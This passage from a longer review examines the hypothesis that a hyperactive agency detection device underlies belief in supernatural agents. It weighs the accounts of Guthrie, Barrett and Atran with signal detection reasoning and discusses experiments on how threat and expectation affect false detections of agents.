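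Suppose the walker searches the grass and finds nothing. He can decide that he misheard, as people often do, or that the thing in the grass is invisible. To reach the second conclusion, he needs the idea of an invisible agent, and most people who have that idea got it from someone else. Andersen, following the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, observes that most religious people did not become religious by perceiving a supernatural agent. The strongest predictors of how religious someone is are factors such as upbringing, religious schooling and attendance at rituals.

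The last step is the spread of the belief, and rival theories of it need no false detections. According to one, ideas that break a few ordinary expectations, such as a person who walks through walls, spread well because they are easy to remember. According to another, people take a special interest in beings who know their secrets. Andersen concludes that accounts like these can explain, without appealing to perception, why supernatural agents are so common.

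Guthrie objects in his commentary on the article that this leads to an infinite regress, because if people believe what others taught them, we still have to explain why the others believed it. He is right that teaching can't be the whole explanation. But a dream, a story to frighten children or a guess about the cause of an illness could have started the belief just as well as a noise in the grass.

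In the walker example, the later links can affect the number of beliefs more than the bias does. In a thousand rustles, the biased walker reacts to about 720 gusts, and an unbiased walker with the same hearing reacts to about 200. If each believes there is an animal every time he reacts, the bias multiplies false detections by three or four. Now suppose that one false detection in 10,000 normally becomes a lasting belief, but one in 100 does among people who grew up with ghost stories. The stories then multiply the number of lasting beliefs by a hundred. The rates at which detections become beliefs are invented, but even an unbiased listener with imperfect hearing makes many false detections that could become beliefs. Willard and Russell-Wilks similarly argue that if occasional errors are enough, researchers need to explain when and why people elaborate on an error instead of dismissing it.

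### Guthrie, Barrett and Atran

Guthrie thinks perceiving is a kind of betting, because everything people perceive is open to interpretation. People bet on whatever would matter most if it were true, "the burglar, not the wind". They make sense of things by fitting models to them, and they try the model of an agent, especially a human one, first. Humans can cause so many kinds of event that this model often fits well enough for people to keep it. Guthrie adds that importance isn't the only influence, because a model must also resemble the thing in question and reflect how likely it is to occur. He expects the habit to work in much the same way across most times and places, and he regards religion as a whole as its by-product.

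In Barrett's version, the device's activity depends on a person's history and disposition. It also rises with urgency, when people are looking for prey or think something may be hunting them.

In his 2002 book *In Gods We Trust*, the anthropologist Scott Atran proposes that the mind has a module, or specialised part, that detects agents. Its proper domain is the information it evolved to handle, namely signs of real agents. Its actual domain is everything that meets its input conditions, such as anything that seems to move by itself, which includes a dry leaf skittering across a path as well as a mouse. Like Barrett, Atran expects more mistakes when there is danger, and he also mentions situations that promise some opportunity. He uses the module to explain why every culture has malevolent gods, and children's attachment to their caregivers to explain benevolent ones.

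| | Guthrie | Barrett | Atran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people detect absent agents | They try a human-like model before others | An evolved device reports agents on slight evidence | A module responds to anything that meets its input conditions |
| When they do it most | Wherever things are ambiguous, in danger or not | When they hunt or feel hunted, with differences between people | When uncertainty comes with danger or opportunity |
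| What this explains about religion | Religion as a whole | Belief in supernatural agents, and later only its support | Malevolent gods |

These versions predict different results from the same experiment. Suppose volunteers judge whether blurred shapes are people, first in a comfortable room and then somewhere frightening. Guthrie's account predicts that they will lean about equally towards seeing people in both places. Barrett and Atran would expect the lean to grow with fear. If it stayed the same, that would count against them but not against Guthrie. If there were no lean in the comfortable room and a strong one in the frightening place, that would count against Guthrie. Barrett's version is the hardest of the three to refute, since he can attribute a missing effect to the volunteers' histories and dispositions.

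Atran's distinction between domains also explains false alarms without any bias toward detecting agents. If leaves and mice meet the same input conditions, the module lacks the sensitivity to distinguish them, and it would classify some leaves as mice even with a neutral criterion. To predict that people report too many agents, and don't just confuse agents with other things, Atran also needs the argument about unequal costs, which he accepts, as do Guthrie and Barrett.

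Andersen mainly objects that Barrett and Atran say what sets off the device or module but not how it works. That makes it hard to predict how much a given amount of fear or fog should increase false detections. He finds Guthrie's account of the mechanism more detailed. Guthrie doesn't think his theory needs a specialised device. He also rejects the suggestion that people are too sensitive to agents, and says that on most accounts like his, human sensitivity is about right. So the word "hyperactive" suits Barrett's theory better than Guthrie's, although both predict many false alarms.

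Sasaki and Cohen (2017), in *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model*, argue for specialised mechanisms. Any object fits countless descriptions. The thing in the grass might be solid, or heavier than the walker, or worth less than ten dollars. Sasaki and Cohen ask why it occurs to the walker so quickly that it might be an agent, and answer that a specialised mechanism brings this possibility to mind. That is a reason to think that agents are among the first possibilities the mind considers. It doesn't show that people accept the possibility too readily, which the hyperactive version requires.

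### Moving triangles and faces in the clouds

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which triangles and a circle moved in and around a box. Nearly all the viewers described it as a story about people, full of anger and jealousy. Between them, Guthrie, Barrett and Atran cite this film and later experiments like it, some with infants. Writers on the theory usually take the results to show that people readily see agency in very simple lifeless things, even when they know it isn't there.

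Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that Heider and Simmel deliberately made the shapes move like agents, to test whether movement alone, without faces or body language, was enough for viewers to infer motives. In nature only living things move that way. In signal detection terms, the viewers detected a real signal, movement designed to look intentional, so their stories are not false alarms. Willard and Russell-Wilks add that the viewers didn't believe the shapes were alive. In their view, viewers were describing the scene they thought the experimenters wanted to portray, much as someone might call a puppet jealous.

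The film also couldn't have revealed a bias, because every viewer saw shapes that moved like agents. Measuring a bias would require mixing in films of shapes that drift aimlessly and counting how often people see agents in those. Later research suggests that viewers are quite good at telling the two kinds of movement apart. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite experiments in which removing or changing a single cue of agency stopped people from seeing the shapes as agents and left them struggling to say what was going on. Infants, too, need several cues before they treat something as an agent. Andersen, citing a 2002 study by Fulvia Castelli and colleagues, says that people respond to movement as though an agent were behind it only when something inside the object seems to be driving it.

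The film does give some support to another step in the hypothesis, from detecting an agent to crediting it with a mind. Viewers attributed jealousy to moving triangles when asked only to say what they saw. But they had watched a whole sequence of approaches and retreats, which gives much more evidence about motives than the single rustle the walker hears.

Faces in clouds are a better case, because nobody put them there. People also commonly see faces in toast, rock formations and random noise, an experience psychologists call pareidolia. It is a false alarm, at least for a moment. Willard and Russell-Wilks, citing a 2020 study by Susan Wardle and colleagues, report that the mistake ends after about 250 milliseconds. That is long enough to start a flinch but leaves little time for a belief to form. Seeing a face also doesn't by itself lead people to think that the cloud is alive, and Guthrie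 had noted that people often dismiss such faces as unreal.

People interpret illusory faces in skewed ways, such as giving them an age or a sex or deciding that the face in the toast is Jesus. Willard and Russell-Wilks think people learn these leanings rather than getting them from perception. Someone who had never seen a picture of Jesus would be unlikely to see him in toast. This fits a chain in which false detections provide occasions for belief and culture supplies its content, but it gives no reason to think that false detections are unusually frequent.

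In his commentary, Guthrie maintains that massive evidence supports his view, from fields as different as art history and the study of animal behaviour. He also mentions that newborns prefer to look at even crude drawings of faces. Andersen accepts that people and animals often see agents that aren't there, but he thinks Guthrie has yet to show that they make this mistake more often than others. People sometimes take a boulder for a bear, he writes, but they also mistake paper for plastic, lizards for leaves and cats for cushions. The last two examples are misses, in which people fail to recognise an animal that is there.

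No number of anecdotes can settle this, because nobody knows how many mistakes of other kinds went unrecorded. People probably also remember and retell mistaking a branch for a burglar more often than mistaking a cat for a cushion. The babies' preference shows an early interest in faces, which is compatible with being very accurate about them.

### What a false alarm does to a hunt

The evolutionary premise is that false alarms do little harm. Boyer argued in 2001 that there must be a point at which natural selection would no longer favour a mind so prone to false inferences. With the walker's numbers, a bias towards seeing animals is worthwhile only when a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. A needless step back on a path to the river does almost no harm, but if the walker is creeping up on a deer, the same step may lose him the deer. Suppose this raises the harm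 of a false alarm from 1 to 20, while the harm of a miss stays at 100. The best criterion then moves from −1.6 to about +0.4, and he should react to 13% of gusts instead of 80%.

Andersen raises a related problem, taken from a 2015 article by Adam Green. A device that detects agents everywhere is hard to reconcile with the precision people need to hunt large game together. In a group of five hunters waiting in silence, one sudden movement could scare off the herd. If each hunter reacts to 80% of gusts, and they err independently, the chance that all five stay still through a single gust is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10,000. If each reacts to 13%, the chance is about one half. Because they all hear the same gust, their errors won't be fully independent, and the true figures would be higher. But the group can still tolerate far fewer false alarms than a lone hunter.

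This is a particular problem for Barrett's version, in which the device becomes more active when people are looking for prey, because it would be most prone to false alarms when those alarms do the most harm.

A defender could reply that a false detection need only make the hunter attend to the sound for a moment, not run away. False alarms would then do little harm, which fits how quickly people correct illusory faces. But the more easily people correct false detections, the less plausible it is that these gave rise to gods, even though it becomes more plausible that evolution tolerated them. The theory needs errors that did hunters little harm but that they kept believing. Perhaps there were some, such as false detections prompted by night noises that nobody investigated. In that case religion would come from a small and unusual group of errors, and a high overall rate of false detection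 would matter much less.

### Encouraging beliefs instead of creating them

In a 2008 article with Jonathan Lanman, Barrett conceded that people don't invent a spirit every time leaves rustle. They usually override the detection and only occasionally attach significance to it. He and Lanman suggested that false detections play a smaller role, by encouraging, strengthening and helping to spread beliefs that a culture already has. Someone who has heard that a house is haunted, and then senses a presence behind her on the stairs, has her own evidence for the haunting and an experience to tell others about.

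This version avoids several weak links in the original chain. The woman on the stairs doesn't have to come up with the idea of an invisible agent or construct a mind for it, because her neighbours have already told her who the ghost was and what it wants. If she turns round and sees nobody, she already has an explanation. Andersen accepts this much, and he expects religions that give their followers such experiences to do better, other things being equal, than religions that don't.

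The disadvantage is that Barrett introduced the device to explain why people everywhere believe in supernatural agents, and the revised version takes those beliefs for granted. Willard argues in her commentary that, if people have no special readiness to detect agents, little remains except confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already thinks. Confirmation bias would support any belief, so it can't explain why so many beliefs are about agents. She suggests dropping agency detection from the explanation of religion.

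Andersen thinks she goes too far, since people respond quite differently to a bump they attribute to a burglar than to one they attribute to the refrigerator. That is true, but the difference is in what people do after a detection. It would exist even if they were no quicker to detect burglars than refrigerators, so it doesn't show that the detection device is hyperactive.

Barrett and other founders of the field looked back on its first thirty years in *The cognitive science of religion* (White, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). White, Barrett and colleagues list the idea that an agency detection device explains belief in supernatural agents among the theories that researchers have "contested, falsified, supported, or revised", but don't say which of these words applies to it. They also count the study of how people register the presence of non-human agents among the areas where the field has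 made notable progress.

Andrew Ross Atkinson defended the hypothesis in a 2024 article that also traces its history. According to *What's New in Religion, Brain, and Behavior?*, a notice from CMAC, the research centre that co-sponsors the journal, it is unclear which scholar deserves the main credit for the idea. Willard and Russell-Wilks describe Atkinson's defence as resting on a distinction between two uses of HADD, one to explain how religion originated and the other to explain how existing religious beliefs persist. He thinks that critics have confused the two and rejected the hypothesis because they considered only its role in maintaining belief. In his view, the principle of unequal costs supports both uses.

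The distinction helps with some of the objections. That people today learn religion from their parents is strong evidence about how belief persists, but weak evidence about how it began. Someone who holds that false detections first led people to believe in spirits can accept everything sociologists have found about religious upbringing.

Willard and Russell-Wilks doubt that critics overlooked the question of origins. In their view, researchers knew the claim about origins well, and turned to maintenance to try to save the theory when no evidence of a bias appeared. Barrett had used HADD to explain both origins and maintenance in his 2004 book. Willard and Russell-Wilks's more serious objection is that both uses depend on people detecting too many agents from what they see and hear, and that the principle of unequal costs is not evidence that they do.

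They have the stronger argument here, because nobody can observe the first believers. The only available evidence on whether those believers had such a bias comes from living people, who would have inherited it through evolution. If living people turn out not to have it, a defender could still say that ordinary mistakes about agents started some early beliefs. That would not explain why religions are full of agents, since people also make ordinary mistakes about objects such as paper and cushions.

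## Whether danger makes people detect agents that are absent

Barrett and Atran expect people to detect more absent agents when they feel threatened. If the device works as they describe, frightened people in a laboratory should report an agent more readily than calm people given the same sights and sounds, so their response criterion (c) should be lower. Counting false alarms isn't enough to test this, because false alarms could also increase if fear made people worse at telling whether an agent is present (lower d′).

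The word "hyperactive" also implies that calm people lean towards seeing agents. Either prediction could be wrong while the other is right. If someone's c fell from +0.5 to +0.2 under threat, that would support Barrett and Atran on the effect of danger, but the person would still be biased against reporting agents.

### Pictures, horror music and a virtual basement

Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested both predictions in six experiments with 233 participants, most of them students in Amsterdam.

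In four of the experiments, participants looked for a walking person, shown as 12 white dots at the joints, among 48, 96 or 192 distracting dots. In half of the trials, the researchers scattered the walker's dots across the screen but kept their movements, so the same motion appeared without a person. After each two-second clip, participants said whether they had perceived a human agent. The researchers asked them to trust their first impression.

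In two of these four experiments, participants saw a picture for half a second before each clip. The threatening pictures included a snake, a lion and a knife pointing at the viewer. One experiment compared them with equally exciting but pleasant pictures, such as fireworks, and the other with equally unpleasant but less exciting ones, such as a dirty toilet. In the remaining two experiments, participants heard Penderecki's *Threnody to the Victims of Hiroshima* or Grieg's "Morning Mood" throughout the task. Everyone heard both pieces in one of these experiments, but in the other each group heard only one, which made the purpose harder to guess.

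A fifth experiment kept the music but had participants watch six-second clips of geometrical shapes, adapted from Heider and Simmel's film, and judge whether the shapes moved intentionally. In the sixth, participants wore a virtual reality headset and walked around either a dark basement from a horror game or a desert while listening to bursts of white noise, half of which contained a man's voice saying a Dutch number word.

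The table gives p-values for the effect of threat on c and d′. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if threat had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below .05 as evidence of an effect.

| Threat and control | Task | People analysed | Anxiety on a 1–5 scale (threat / control) | p for c | p for d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous / exciting pictures | Walker | 30 | not measured | .717 | .337 |
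| Dangerous / disgusting pictures | Walker | 32 | 1.87 / 2.00 | .178 | .324 |
| Horror / calm music, same people | Walker | 31 | 2.55 / 1.87 | .071 | .379 |
| Horror / calm music, separate groups | Walker | 58 | not reported | .163 | .230 |
| Horror / calm music | Moving shapes | 37 | 1.49 / 1.13 | .820 | .013 |
| Virtual basement / desert | Voices | 31 | 2.82 / 1.80 | .256 | .192 |

Threat did not reliably change c in any experiment. The lowest p-value was .071, and if threat had no effect, at least one of six experiments would give a p-value that low about a third of the time. The basement frightened people most, yet participants reported, if anything, more voices in the desert. Maij and colleagues pooled four of the experiments, with 130 people, and again found no effect of threat on c (p = .78). Threat changed d′ only once, when horror music made it harder for participants to tell intentional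 movement from other movement.

The results on participants' default bias are clearer. In all five experiments about the presence of a person or a voice, c was above zero, so participants leaned towards saying that nobody was there. Across the six experiments, participants still reported an agent on about 26% of the trials without one. Maij and colleagues accept that people often detect agents in ambiguous material, but they think "hypersensitive" is the wrong word.

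Moving shapes gave a different result. Participants saw intention in 96% of the clips that showed it, in 55% of the clips with random movement and in 10% of the clips where shapes bounced off each other mechanically. Maij and colleagues describe the resulting c as negative but close to zero. Their average rates, put into the formula, give about −0.66, so the bias toward seeing intention may be larger than they suggest. This value depends heavily on which clips count as noise, since the random clips alone would give −0.95 and the mechanical ones alone −0.25. The shapes in the random clips also could not touch each other, which may have made them look as though they were avoiding each other.

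Even so, only a third of the clips showed intentional movement, so someone trying to be right as often as possible would have leaned towards answering no. This is the best evidence in the six experiments that people see too much agency, but it concerns intention. The participants already had moving shapes in front of them, so their errors are weak evidence about whether a person in an empty wood will think that something is there.

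Fear did make the shapes' intentions seem worse, but it did not make participants more likely to see an intention. On a scale from 1 (positive) to 9 (negative), they rated the intentions in the intentional clips at 7.02 with horror music and 6.56 with calm music.

### A forest with nobody in it

Maij and colleagues point out, as a weakness of their own design, that the threat was unrelated to what participants were trying to detect. A photograph of a lion gives people no reason to look for a pedestrian among white dots. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, made the agents themselves the threat.

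Szymanek and colleagues had participants walk for five minutes through a dark virtual forest in thick fog. Participants heard in a recording that beings lived there and that they should press a button whenever they felt they had detected one. Half of them, chosen at random, heard that the beings were hostile, and the others heard that they were neutral. The researchers designed the recordings to make both groups expect the same number of beings. The forest contained none, so every press was a false alarm. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They predicted that people who expected hostile beings would press more often.

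Szymanek and colleagues tested 227 people and kept 199, after excluding, among others, 28 who had guessed the purpose. The recording raised anxiety modestly. On a scale from 9 to 45, the hostile group averaged 18.75 and the neutral group 16.54. The hostile group averaged 4.89 button presses and the neutral group 3.08. This difference was in the predicted direction but missed the usual significance threshold (p = .060), and they concluded that the study had not confirmed their hypothesis.

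A non-significant result is not evidence that there is no effect, so they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can exclude every effect large enough to matter. They set the smallest effect of interest at 0.15 of a standard deviation, or 0.92 presses in either direction. Equivalence required the whole 90% interval for the difference between the groups to lie within that range. The interval ran from 0.34 to 3.19 extra presses in the hostile group, so the test did not establish equivalence.

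The equivalence test could hardly have succeeded, because the interval was 2.85 presses wide and the permitted range only 1.84. The interval would not have fitted even if the two groups had pressed equally often. With about 100 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but the observed difference was closer to 0.3. The interval excludes zero, but this is weak support for the hypothesis because the calculation assumes roughly bell-shaped data. About a third of the participants never pressed, and one pressed 61 times, so Szymanek and colleagues had good reason to rely on a test without that assumption. The result is best read as undecided, leaning slightly towards an effect of threat.

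More anxious participants also pressed more often, with a correlation of 0.24 across both groups. But they filled in the anxiety questionnaire after leaving the forest. Someone who had just heard footsteps behind him would probably report more anxiety, so the detections may have caused the anxiety. Heart rate recorded during the walk might have helped settle this, but the readings were unreliable, with some above 200 beats a minute.

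According to participants' descriptions, most detections came from sounds, and some people had mistaken the footsteps of their own virtual body for someone else's. Only three reported seeing a being. People in the hostile group tended to imagine predators or the horror character Slenderman, while people in the neutral group imagined forest fairies and shy, harmless creatures. As with the moving shapes, the threat seems to have affected what people thought they had met more clearly than how often they thought they had met something.

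The study could not measure c, because a hit requires an agent to be present and the forest had none. It does give indirect evidence on whether people are biased towards detecting agents by default. The participants were in fog, with forest noises around them, and a recording had told them that beings were nearby, yet 35% of them detected nothing in five minutes. That is hard to reconcile with a device that responds to the slightest cue. The figure may be a little too high, since 19 participants regretted not pressing at some point, mostly when they had held back because they thought a sound or a feeling of presence didn't count.

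### Evidence that fear does matter

Hoskin, Hunter and Woodruff (2014), in *The effect of psychological stress and expectation on auditory perception*, found that stress made anxious people more inclined to hear speech in noise. Hoskin's doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Psychological Stress on Auditory Perception* (2014), describes the experiment more fully. He had expected such an effect based on error management theory.

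Seventy participants listened to sentences in which white noise either covered or replaced the last word, and said whether they had heard speech in the noise. The noise contained speech in half of the 288 trials. Between trials, they looked for a yellow dot on pictures. In half of the blocks, these pictures were unpleasant, such as ones of severe injuries and dead animals, and a red screen warned participants that more were coming.

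Stress had no effect on sensitivity or response bias in the group as a whole. But the more anxious a person generally was, the more stress shifted them towards reporting speech. Differences in anxiety accounted for about 8% of the variation between people in this shift and 11% of the variation in how much stress raised their false alarms.

This supports a link between fear and false detection, though less strongly than the hypothesis needs. If the average shift was about zero and anxious people shifted towards yes, then calmer people must have shifted slightly towards no. A mechanism that all humans inherited should move most people in the same direction. Hoskin predicted the link with anxiety in advance, but it was one of eleven predictions, several of which failed.

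Maij and colleagues similarly found that people who agreed with statements such as "I often fear for my own safety" leaned more towards reporting agents. But they did so in the calm conditions as well as the threatening ones, and threat did not increase the difference. So both studies connect a fearful temperament with false detections, but only Hoskin's connects it with a reaction to stress. Some people may have learned to expect others in the dark, or they may have been born more jumpy, and neither study can distinguish these explanations.

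Dudley, Dodgson and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of arousal on auditory threat detection*, tested 66 undergraduates and found that people in a state of high arousal correctly detected more threats in sounds but also reported more threats that were absent. A second experiment, which corrected some weaknesses of the first, again found that arousal made people report more threats. Error management theory predicts this combination of more hits and more false alarms. However, participants were detecting threats, and a sound can be threatening without coming from an agent, so the result would fit a general alertness to danger just as well as a mechanism for detecting agents.

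Maij and colleagues cite an experiment by Prinz and Seidel in which people who heard fearful music were more likely to mistake a rope for a snake. According to Szymanek and colleagues, studies by Nieuwboer and by van Elk found that threat increased agency detection, although in those studies too the threat was unrelated to the detection task.

Outside the laboratory, a survey asked 583 people about spiritual, religious, supernatural or paranormal experiences, and just over half reported at least one. Eighty people described an encounter with a non-religious supernatural agent, such as a ghost. These encounters were more likely than the other kinds of experience to have happened somewhere threatening and ambiguous, and to have involved unpleasant feelings.

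This fits Barrett's prediction about when the device is most active, and unlike the experiments it concerns experiences that people took to be supernatural. But it relies on memory, and a place where someone thinks he met a ghost is likely to seem threatening to him afterwards, even if it didn't before. The tradition that ghosts appear at night may also lead people to blame a ghost for a noise that they would put down to the plumbing during the day. Because the survey counts only the experiences, and not how often people were in threatening places without having one, it can't show whether such places raise the rate of false detection. The pattern also applied to encounters outside religion, so it fits experiences of ghosts better than experiences of gods.

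Willard and Russell-Wilks's claim that no evidence supports the hypothesis is too strong if taken literally, because Hoskin's result, the survey and perhaps the forest study give some support to the idea that fear makes false detections more likely, at least in some people. The claim is much more defensible if it means only that no evidence shows a general lean towards detecting agents. Willard and Russell-Wilks also cite Maij and colleagues for the stronger view that people are reluctant to detect agents, but that conclusion depends on how far results from students watching dots on a screen generalise.

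### What costless trials can show

Participants in these experiments lost nothing by being wrong. The students in Amsterdam received course credits or five euros however they answered. Maij and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could argue the theory predicts no bias here, because it is about errors with unequal consequences. They reply, crediting McKay, that only a task in which both errors have equal consequences can show whether people bring a bias with them or are merely being cautious.

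Whether the null results hurt the hypothesis therefore depends on what people are supposed to have inherited. One possibility is a habit of overestimating the odds that an agent is present. Half of the walker trials contained a walker, and people answered correctly about 70% of the time, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. At that sensitivity, someone who doubled the odds in every trial would have a criterion (c) of −0.69 and report a walker in 58% of the trials without one, and someone who overestimated the odds tenfold would report one in 96%. The participants averaged 26% across the six experiments. Even a small inherited overestimate should have been obvious, unless something cancelled it.

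Low expectations could have hidden a bias toward saying yes. The instructions, as Maij and colleagues describe them, said only that a walker might or might not be present. A participant who overestimated the odds tenfold, but began by assuming that only one trial in eleven had a walker, would have shown no bias. Participants seem unlikely to have kept that assumption through a long series of trials, half of which contained a walker. People may also hold back when they notice that they are saying yes nearly every time. Telling participants the true proportion would remove the first problem, and giving some of them only a few trials would reduce the second.

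Alternatively, people may have inherited a rule that adjusts to the consequences of errors. It would produce no bias toward detecting agents in a task where errors have no consequences, so these null results don't count against it. But such a rule only requires people to act cautiously, which can't explain why they believe in spirits.

A better defense of the idea that danger makes people detect absent agents is that the threat in these experiments was mild. Average anxiety never rose above 2.82 on a five-point scale, and in the comparison with disgusting pictures it didn't rise at all. People in a virtual basement know they can take the headset off. Maij and colleagues answer that a hypersensitive device should respond to even a small rise in anxiety. This is a good argument against a device that responds to slight danger, but a weaker one against a device that responds only to serious danger.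 The second kind of device, however, would make fewer false detections and so provide fewer occasions for belief.

The tasks also can't rule out a brief false detection that people correct before they answer. Participants in the walker experiments replied about half a second after a two-second clip, which left plenty of time for such a correction. The results measure the judgement people settled on, which is what matters for the explanation of religion.

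Several findings still count against the idea that people by default detect agents on slight evidence. In five experiments, participants leaned towards answering no, although yes was the right answer half the time and they were not penalised for saying it too often. Stress did not shift the responses of Hoskin's participants as a group. A third of the people in the foggy forest detected nobody, although they had been told to expect company. The effect of danger is less settled, because none of these studies put participants in much danger.

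### An experiment with real stakes

The listening test described earlier could separate biased belief from caution. To test the effect of danger, it would need participants who are actually afraid and a comparison with dangers that are not agents.

Participants could sit in the dark and listen for approaching footsteps in noise in some blocks, and for falling stones in others. The researchers would adjust the sounds beforehand until both were equally hard to hear, and tell participants that half the clips contain the target. After each clip, participants would say whether the target was there and estimate the probability that it was, and they would be paid more for accurate estimates.

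In the calm blocks, a missed target and a false alarm would cost participants the same small sum. In the frightening blocks, the payments would stay the same, but participants would know that a painful though harmless electric shock could come at any moment, whatever they answered. This would raise fear without changing which answer is best. In a third kind of block, a missed target would bring a shock, while a false alarm would still cost only the small sum.

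The accounts then predict different results.

| Account | Calm, equal costs | Random shocks, equal costs | Shocks for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs with caution | c near 0 for both sounds | No change | c falls equally for both; probabilities stay accurate |
| Barrett's device | c below 0 for footsteps only | c falls further for footsteps | c falls for both, more for footsteps; probabilities too high for footsteps |
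| Guthrie's default model | c below 0 for footsteps only | No further change | c falls for both; probabilities too high for footsteps |
| General jumpiness | c near 0 for both sounds | c falls for both | c falls for both; probabilities too high for both |

About 200 people, each tested in every condition, would give a good chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, and slightly more would be enough to show that any shift was smaller than that. If fear lowered c for footsteps but not for stones, that would be the evidence for Barrett's account that existing studies lack. If it lowered c equally for both, danger would make people quicker to report anything dangerous, and a mechanism specific to agents would be unnecessary.

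## Expectation as a source of false detections

Fear has little reliable effect on how readily people report an agent, but telling them how many agents to expect has a much clearer effect. Andersen's alternative to the hyperactive device centres on expectation and is based on predictive processing, which he calls predictive coding. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register next, and normally uses any difference between prediction and input, called a prediction error, to improve its predictions. But it gives these errors less weight when the input is probably unreliable, as it is in fog or darkness, so what people perceive in those conditions depends more on what they expected.

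On this account, people detect agents that aren't there when they think an agent is likely and their senses give them poor information. Andersen writes that someone whose shoe bumps into something at night will probably experience it as a snake in a snake pit and as a stone in a stone quarry. Neither mistake requires a mechanism devoted to detecting agents.

### The same rustle on two paths

Suppose a companion has told the walker that animals cause three in four rustles on the river path but only one in four on the hill path. He hears the same faint rustle on each path. A rustle caused by an animal is twice as likely to sound like this as one caused by the wind, so the likelihood ratio L is 2. On the river path, the odds of an animal start at 3 to 1 and rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. On the hill path, they start at 1 to 3 and rise to 2 to 3, or 40%. If he settles on the more likely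 cause, he takes the same sound for an animal on the river path and for the wind on the hill path.

A listener with a fixed bias, who overestimates the odds of an animal fourfold everywhere, would hear an animal on both paths. The table shows the probability each listener assigns to an animal, and adds a clearer sound that an animal would make 100 times as often as the wind.

| Path | Faint rustle, no lean | Faint rustle, fixed lean | Clear sound, no lean |
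|---|---|---|---|
| River (75% animals) | 86% | 96% | 99.7% |
| Hill (25% animals) | 40% | 73% | 97% |

With the clear sound, what the companion said hardly matters. That is why Andersen's model needs poor input as well as a high expectation.

The formula for the best criterion gives the same result in general. If both errors are equally bad, c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′, which is −1.10/d′ for a listener who expects 75% animals and +1.10/d′ for one who expects 25%. The difference is 2.2/d′, or 0.73 when d′ is 3 and 2.2 when d′ is 1. So expectation should shift c most when the signal is hardest to make out. A fourfold bias towards yes would lower c by 1.39/d′. This effect also grows as the signal gets harder to make out, but it always favours yes, whereas expectation can shift c in either direction.

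Both accounts can therefore explain why people who expect an agent detect more nonexistent ones in fog. They differ about people who have no reason to expect an agent, since only a fixed bias toward detecting agents would make these people report more of them as the sensory input gets worse. They also differ about targets other than agents. Andersen proposes asking people to watch for tumbleweed or falling rocks in a virtual world that contains neither. His model predicts that people will report more of these in fog too, while the hyperactive device gives no reason to expect that.

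### Experiments that change what people expect

Some early evidence comes from a test of the neuroscientist Michael Persinger's claim that a helmet emitting weak magnetic fields could make 80% of people sense a presence. In 2005 the psychologist Pehr Granqvist and colleagues borrowed the equipment from Persinger's laboratory and compared the effects of the helmet switched on and off in a double-blind trial. The magnetic field made no difference. Some participants in both conditions had unusual experiences, and the more suggestible ones had more of them. Persinger objected that the team had used the equipment wrongly, and they replied that he had approved the settings himself.

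Andersen and colleagues then used a helmet that could not have had any physical effect. They told participants that it would make them sense a presence, and blocked most sights and sounds. This was enough to produce such experiences, and spiritists reported significantly more of them than a control group did. The result fits the model, but suggestible people may also report what they think the experimenter wants to hear, and spiritists differ from other people in more than their expectations.

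In a virtual reality experiment published in 2019, Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues varied participants' expectations directly. Participants explored an environment without any agents, as in the later foggy forest experiment. According to Szymanek and colleagues' summary, participants led to expect more agents reported more of them, and poorer sensory conditions also increased false detections.

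Like the forest study, this one couldn't measure c or d′, but experiments that mix real signals with noise can. Szymanek, Homan and colleagues published a preregistered study of voice detection in 2024. According to *I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026), it showed that expectation and sensory unreliability affect hearing too. The 2026 experiment applied the idea to sight, with walkers made of moving dots like those Maij and colleagues had used.

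Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol tested 74 Polish-speaking adults with an average age of 23. Each person watched 160 two-second displays, half of which contained a human walker, and said whether a walker was present. Between 24 and 192 distracting dots covered each display. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that 75% of the displays contained a walker, and told the other group 25%. They repeated the figure in a break halfway through.

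The group that expected more walkers had a lower c, so they were readier to say yes. The groups differed by 0.79 standard deviations with the fewest distracting dots and by 1.55 with the most. The table converts the published effect sizes into differences in c and gives the smallest difference expected if both groups had fully believed what they were told and applied Bayes' rule to it. Each person saw only 20 displays of each kind at each noise level, which keeps d′ below 4 with the usual correction for perfect scores. Since d′ also fell as noise rose, 2.2/d′ gives a minimum for each row.

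| Distracting dots | Difference in c | Difference with full trust |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.27 | at least 0.55 |
| 48 | 0.28 | at least 0.66 |
| 96 | 0.47 | at least 0.92 |
| 192 | 0.53 | at least 1.18 |

Expectation had the predicted effect, but participants shifted at most about half as far as they would have if they had fully trusted the percentages. This is reasonable, because the percentages were false, as anyone could see from the displays with few dots.

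However, people in both groups leaned further towards no as the number of dots increased, which neither account predicts. Szymanek and colleagues rightly conclude that this counts strongly against a device that reports agents whenever the evidence is ambiguous. It also fits poorly with a simple version of Andersen's model, in which people who expect 75% walkers should say yes more often as the display gets harder to read. Participants may have said yes only when they could pick out something that looked like a walker, and kept roughly the same standard throughout. Since c is the cut-off minus half of d′, a fixed cut-off produces a rising c as sensitivity falls.

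The change over time also fits the model poorly. Andersen expects people to learn from experience how common agents are, so the effect of a false percentage should fade. But expectation affected c only in the two noisiest conditions in the first half of the experiment, and at every noise level in the second half. The reminder during the break may have restored any trust the participants had lost.

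By the halfway point, 26 participants had guessed the purpose of the study. The difference in c between the two expectation groups was 0.08 among these people, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.52 among the rest. Szymanek and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming. It does weaken the concern that participants were just trying to please the experimenters, because those who had guessed the purpose did not show the effect the experimenters wanted. Szymanek and colleagues take it as a sign that information about agents affects detection only if people believe it.

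### Seeing an agent or guessing that there is one

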